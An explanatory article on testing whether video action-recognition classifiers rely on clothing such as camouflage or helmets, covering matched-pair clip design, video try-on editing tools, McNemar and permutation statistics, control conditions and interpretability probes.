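A matched-pair test should show every movement in every outfit, with the same body, camera, lighting and background. The actions should include some that usually go with the garment and some that don't. For camouflage, the tester might use marching and mopping a floor, each in camouflage and in ordinary clothes.

A classifier that treats camouflage as a sign of marching would do better on marching clips and worse on mopping clips when the person wears camouflage. If the test contained equal numbers of both, the gain and the loss could cancel in the overall accuracy. The tester should therefore report accuracy for each action as well as overall.

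How a tester chooses the camera position and background can also bias the comparison. Băltărețu and colleagues used one skin texture to find settings in which the models did well, then rendered the same movements with the other six textures. If a tester did this with clothes, the outfit used to choose the settings would have a small advantage, because some settings would have scored well with it by luck. Choosing the settings on different movements from those used in the comparison avoids this.

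### Filmed, rendered or edited pairs?

No source of matched pairs combines real pictures with a guarantee that only the clothes differ.

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed actors | Real people in real clothes | The movement varies between takes | Repeated takes in the same outfit |
| Rendered figures | Exactly the same movement | The pictures may look unreal to the model | Accuracy in ordinary clothes |
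| Edited video | Real movement and scenery | The editor may change more than the garment | Tracking points in both clips |

Băltărețu and colleagues decided against filming because actors vary their timing and joint positions, and the lighting can change. These differences are a serious problem when comparing a single pair of takes, but researchers can measure their effect by filming each outfit several times. Suppose the predicted label differs in 15% of pairs of takes in the same outfit and in 22% of pairs in different outfits. The change of clothes would then plausibly explain the extra seven percentage points.

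Repeating the recordings doesn't help if a garment changes the movement every time, as a stiff vest might. To test the effect of a print, the tester could film actors in two uniforms of the same cut and material, one plain and one camouflage. The actors should wear the outfits in random order, so that the same one doesn't always come last, when they are tired.

Rendering removes variation in movement altogether and takes little time. Băltărețu and colleagues needed five to six hours to generate each batch of 1,400 clips. At that rate, eight versions of 400 movements would take about 11 to 14 hours. However, the choice of actions depends on the available recordings. The researchers took their movements from AMASS, a collection of motion-capture data, and used only actions whose labels closely matched labels in Kinetics.

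The larger problem is that classifiers trained on real video may not recognise the rendered actions. Băltărețu and colleagues left two of their five models out of the bias analysis for this reason.

### Can video editors change only the clothes?

Băltărețu and colleagues also considered video generators such as Google's Veo 3, but expected them to introduce artifacts and fail to produce several videos that differ in only one attribute. Since then, developers have improved video virtual try-on models, which replace the clothes in an existing video and are mainly intended for online shops. These models are better suited to the task, but the published tests don't show that they leave the movement unchanged.

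*InstructVVT* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a video, a picture of a garment and a written instruction. The paper compares it with other try-on models and general video editors. In the table, lower background scores mean less unwanted change, measured on pixels or on an image network's features. Higher garment scores mean the clothes look more like the reference picture.

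| Editor | Background change, pixels | Background change, features | Garment similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructVVT | 0.0468 | 0.0047 | 0.9528 |
| MagicTryOn | 0.0515 | 0.0036 | 0.9102 |
| Kling 1.6 | 0.1662 | 0.0064 | 0.9311 |
| Kling O3 | 0.2040 | 0.0094 | 0.9089 |
| UniVideo | 0.2659 | 0.0091 | 0.9172 |

InstructVVT changed the background's pixels less than a quarter as much as Kling O3, a commercial editor that, according to Shao and colleagues, tends to regenerate a video instead of editing part of it. Action classifiers can depend heavily on the background, so a tester can't assume that even InstructVVT's smaller change is harmless.

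The study does not separately score whether the person's limbs follow the same path as in the original video. A language model assessed motion preservation only as part of a single overall score. That score matched people's rankings of which of two edited videos was better in 65.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score is therefore a poor guarantee that a cyclist's knees move as they did in the original.

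*CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well video editors preserve movement. It uses a program called CoTracker to follow points through the original and edited videos, then compares their paths. Similarity scores for ten general editors ranged from 0.814 to 0.958. However, an editor can score well by changing very little. VACE had the highest score but carried out only 9.69% of the requested edits both correctly and realistically, while Wan2.7 had a motion score of 0.896 and managed 56.89%.

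Some instructions in this benchmark asked for changes to the movement or the camera, so a lower motion score is not always a fault. The instructions also averaged about three edits each, so the scores don't measure how well these editors would do at replacing only a jacket. The tracking method would still be useful for checking matched pairs.

Clothing edits can also add movement. Many try-on models use a mask to mark where the old garment is, and *BooM-VVT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that inaccurate masks often cause jitter and flicker. An action classifier could respond to a flickering sleeve as if the arm had moved. The paper's own model doesn't need a mask, but it follows a sequence of poses, so a wrongly placed elbow could carry over into the edited clip.

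Camouflage is particularly difficult to generate because the print has to move with the cloth as it folds and turns. *TexTailor* (2026) lists texture and pattern among the garment details that general video generators often fail to preserve. If the print slides across a jacket, the new clip contains a motion cue that wasn't in the original.

Try-on methods also limit which outfits and actions a tester can use. According to *OmniTryOn* (2026), existing methods transfer only one garment at a time. Its own model transfers several wearable objects in one pass, so it might be able to add a uniform and a helmet together. *iTryOn* (2026) notes that most methods have been limited to people showing off clothes without handling them, so actions such as unzipping a jacket are poor candidates for a test that uses edited video.

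Models that generate a whole new clip are less suitable than models that edit an existing one. *FashionChameleon* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that generates video from a still picture, a garment image and a text prompt. There is no original movement to preserve, so two clips made with different garments may also show different movements. Song and colleagues also found that several competing models altered garments they were supposed to leave unchanged.

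Another approach is to edit a still picture to show a person in two different outfits, then animate both versions with the same poses from a video, which would keep the intended movement the same. But Cha, Woo and colleagues (2026) say in *Vanast* that dressing and animating the person in separate stages often distorts the garment and makes the person look like someone else. Their model combines the stages to reduce these problems.

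A claim that an image editor preserves pose needs a measurement to support it. Han and colleagues say that body shape and pose stayed the same when they gave performers five kinds of virtual outfit. They had motion-capture positions for the original images, but they don't report checking whether the limbs in the redressed images still matched them.

A tester who uses edited video can reduce these risks by running both clips in each pair through the same editor, giving one a plain jacket and the other a camouflage jacket. Comparing an original clip with an edited one would mix the effect of the jacket with the effect of editing. The tester can also paste the original pixels back outside the garment, and track points on the hands, face and shoes to find pairs in which the movement has changed. The tester should set the rule for discarding pairs before anyone sees the classifier's predictions.

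Rendered pairs are probably the best starting point for testing print or colour if the classifier recognises the actions in them well, because the movement is certain to be the same. A smaller set of filmed pairs can then show whether the result holds for real footage.

### Is the change larger than chance?

Suppose a tester shows 400 movements against foliage, each once in ordinary plain clothes and once in camouflage. The table gives constructed results.

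| | Right in camouflage | Wrong in camouflage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in plain clothes | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Wrong in plain clothes | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 278 | 122 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 69.5%. The classifier gets 260 movements right in both outfits and 82 wrong in both, so the drop comes from the other 58, which it gets right in only one outfit. If camouflage had no effect on accuracy, each of these 58 would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we would expect about 29 of each.

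McNemar's test measures how far the observed numbers are from an equal split. With b movements going from right to wrong and c going from wrong to right,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 18)² / (40 + 18) = 484 / 58 ≈ 8.3

If camouflage made no difference, a value at least this large would occur with probability p ≈ 0.004, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 9.2 points.

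Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had shown 400 movements in plain clothes and a different 400 in camouflage, the same accuracies would give p ≈ 0.08. Some movements are harder to recognise than others, and in an unpaired test this variation makes the effect of the clothes harder to detect.

McNemar's test doesn't count changes from one wrong label to another. If 30 of the 82 movements that were wrong in both outfits received a different wrong label in each, the total would be 40 + 18 + 30 = 88 flips, or 22% of the pairs. The flip rate shows how often appearance affects the label, while McNemar's test shows whether accuracy rises or falls.

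Clothing may still have an effect even if the result isn't significant. If 33 of the 58 movements had gone from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by 2 points and p would be about 0.29. A tester would need many more movements to detect such a small loss.

### Why 400 clips may not be 400 independent results

The calculation assumes that each movement provides independent evidence. This is probably false if 20 actors perform 20 movements each, because one actor's oversized camouflage jacket may cause errors in many of that actor's clips.

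Statisticians often estimate the effect of such grouping with

variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of movements per actor and r is the correlation between the changes in accuracy for two movements by the same actor. With m = 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The 400 movements then provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. McNemar's statistic falls from 8.3 to about 2.9, and p rises to about 0.09, so the loss is no longer significant at the 5% level.

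The tester can instead treat each actor as one result, calculating the change in accuracy for every actor and then working out how often an average change at least as large would arise if the labels "plain" and "camouflage" were swapped at random within actors. There are more than a million ways to swap the labels with 20 actors, but only 32 with five. The smallest possible two-sided p with five actors is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all their scores fell. This test can't reach the 5% level with so few actors, however many clips each one makes.

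Rendered clips aren't fully independent evidence if many of them use the same virtual body or slight variations of one recorded movement. Filming a movement from three angles doesn't triple the independent evidence either. The garments are also a sample, so a test with one camouflage jacket can't show whether the result applies to other camouflage prints.

Testing many garments raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares each of ten garments with plain clothes at the 5% level, and none has an effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Băltărețu and colleagues used for skin textures, would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The example's p-value of 0.004, calculated by treating movements as independent, is just below this threshold. With 20 garments, the threshold would be 0.0025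 and the same p-value would not be significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p with 0.05 / 10, the next smallest with 0.05 / 9 and so on, stopping at the first p above its threshold. The tester should also choose the main garment and the main measure in advance. Otherwise, the tester can easily try several actions and backgrounds and report only the combination with the largest drop.

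### Finding out why the label changed

A drop in accuracy with camouflage could come from the print's association with an action, the uniform's cut, poor visibility or an unfamiliar pattern. Testers can separate these explanations by adding other versions of the same movements.

| Added version or check | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The same clothes, rendered again with a harmless change | Labels that change after any small difference |
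| A plain uniform of the same cut | The uniform's outline |
| The same camouflage on a contrasting background | Blending into the background |
| An unfamiliar print associated with no action | Novelty of the pattern |
| People naming the action in each version | Loss of information needed to recognise the action |

In rendered video, the harmless change might be a slightly different light level or a new random seed. With filmed actors, it can be a second take in the same outfit, and in edited video, the tester can replace a garment with a copy of itself. Suppose the harmless change alters the predicted label in 31 of the 400 rendered movements, or about 8%, but lowers accuracy by only 0.25 points. About a third of the 22% flip rate in the camouflage test would then reflect general instability, but the 5.5-point loss of accuracy would still need an explanation.

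The next table continues the example and gives accuracy for three uniforms of the same cut. The plain uniform should have about the same average colour and brightness as the camouflage.

| Uniform | Against foliage (%) | Against a pale wall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Unfamiliar print | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| Camouflage | 69.5 | 70.0 |

Against foliage, accuracy falls from 75% in ordinary plain clothes to 73.5% in a plain uniform, so the uniform's cut could explain 1.5 points of the original loss. Adding the camouflage print lowers accuracy by another 4 points, both against foliage and against the wall. Blending into the leaves therefore doesn't explain this further loss, which would otherwise nearly disappear in front of the wall.

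The plain uniform has to appear against the wall as well, because changing the background can affect accuracy whatever the person wears. The unfamiliar print lowers accuracy by only half a point, which leaves about 3.5 points that neither visibility nor novelty readily explains. These differences are uncertain, so the tester would need confidence intervals for them.

The unfamiliar print should have patches similar in size and contrast to those in the camouflage, or it may be easier to see. It should be absent from the training clips, as far as anyone can check. Several prints would be better than one, because a single print might resemble something the classifier was trained on.

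If a classifier has learned to associate clothing with particular actions, changing the clothing should also shift its predictions towards those actions. Suppose it labels 26 movements "marching" only when the person wears camouflage and 3 only when the person wears plain clothes. McNemar's test gives 23² / 29 ≈ 18.2, which is much stronger evidence that the classifier links camouflage with marching than the drop in overall accuracy is. If the new errors were spread over dozens of unrelated labels, poor visibility or a general sensitivity to appearance would be a more likely explanation.

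Blurring can help test whether a classifier relies on outline, but it doesn't replace the plain uniform. When Lei and colleagues blurred the edges of their silhouettes, accuracy in identifying players fell by only 0.9 to 3.4 points, so their models evidently didn't need a precise outline. But a thick coat would still look thick after blurring, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of bulky clothing.

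The people who check the clips should choose from the same list of labels as the classifier, or from a shorter list of easily confused actions. Each person should see a given movement in only one outfit, since they might otherwise remember their earlier answer. If their accuracy also fell by five points with camouflage, the clothes may have hidden details needed to recognize the action, and we couldn't attribute the classifier's drop in accuracy to a shortcut.

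### What looking inside the model adds

Some methods examine the classifier's internal activity instead of changing the clothes. Lei and colleagues used saliency maps to add up how much the head, torso, arms and legs contributed to the prediction in each frame. When a model identified players from full pictures, these totals barely changed during the shot, and most of the saliency was on the torso and legs. When a model used silhouettes, the totals for the arms and legs rose as the limbs lifted.

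A tester could measure how much of the saliency falls on a cyclist's helmet and see whether that share stays high while the cyclist pedals. If it did, that would be a reason to test helmets, but it wouldn't show whether the prediction would change if the cyclist took the helmet off.

A concept probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something, such as a helmet, from the action classifier's internal features. If h is the list of features for a clip, a linear probe calculates

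score = w · h + b

and predicts a helmet when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. High accuracy shows that the features contain information about helmets, but the action classifier may not use that information to choose a label.

The probe may not even be detecting helmets. Suppose 90% of cyclists and 10% of walkers wear them, the two actions are equally common, and a classifier that ignores clothing identifies the action from movement 80% of the time. A probe that simply predicts a helmet whenever the classifier says "cycling" will be right in

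0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74% of clips. To avoid this mistake, the tester should train and test the probe on matched pairs, where the action is the same with and without the helmet.

Researchers can then change the features along the direction w and check whether the score for cycling changes. This tests whether the classifier uses that direction, but the direction may represent bicycles or a bent posture as well as helmets. The altered features may also be unlike any that a real video would produce.

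Another approach is to count the units in a network that respond to static or dynamic information. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, compared each unit's responses to pairs of videos. Some pairs showed the same movement in different artistic styles, and others had the same style but a different order of frames. A unit carries dynamic information if it responds similarly to the same movement in different styles, and static information if it responds similarly when only the frame order differs. A unit can carry both.

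Kowal and colleagues used these similarities to estimate how many units encode each kind of information. Most of the action classifiers they examined were biased towards static information, although some two-stream networks with connections between the streams were more balanced. Those models are now several years old, but researchers could apply the method to newer ones.

The number of static units can't show how much a classifier relies on clothing. Static units may respond to a lawn, a bicycle or a bent back as well as to a jersey. Changing the artistic style leaves most outlines in place, so a unit that responds to the shape of a coat could count as dynamic. The number of units is also a poor measure of their influence, since a network could have hundreds of static units that barely affect the label and a few that often determine it.

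Measures of a model's internal features are most useful alongside matched pairs of clips. If adding a helmet changes the predicted action, a tester can compare the two clips' features layer by layer to find where they begin to differ. A difference in the early layers is expected because the images differ. If that difference shrinks in later layers for most pairs but persists in pairs where the prediction changes, the later layers are a sensible place to look for the cause.
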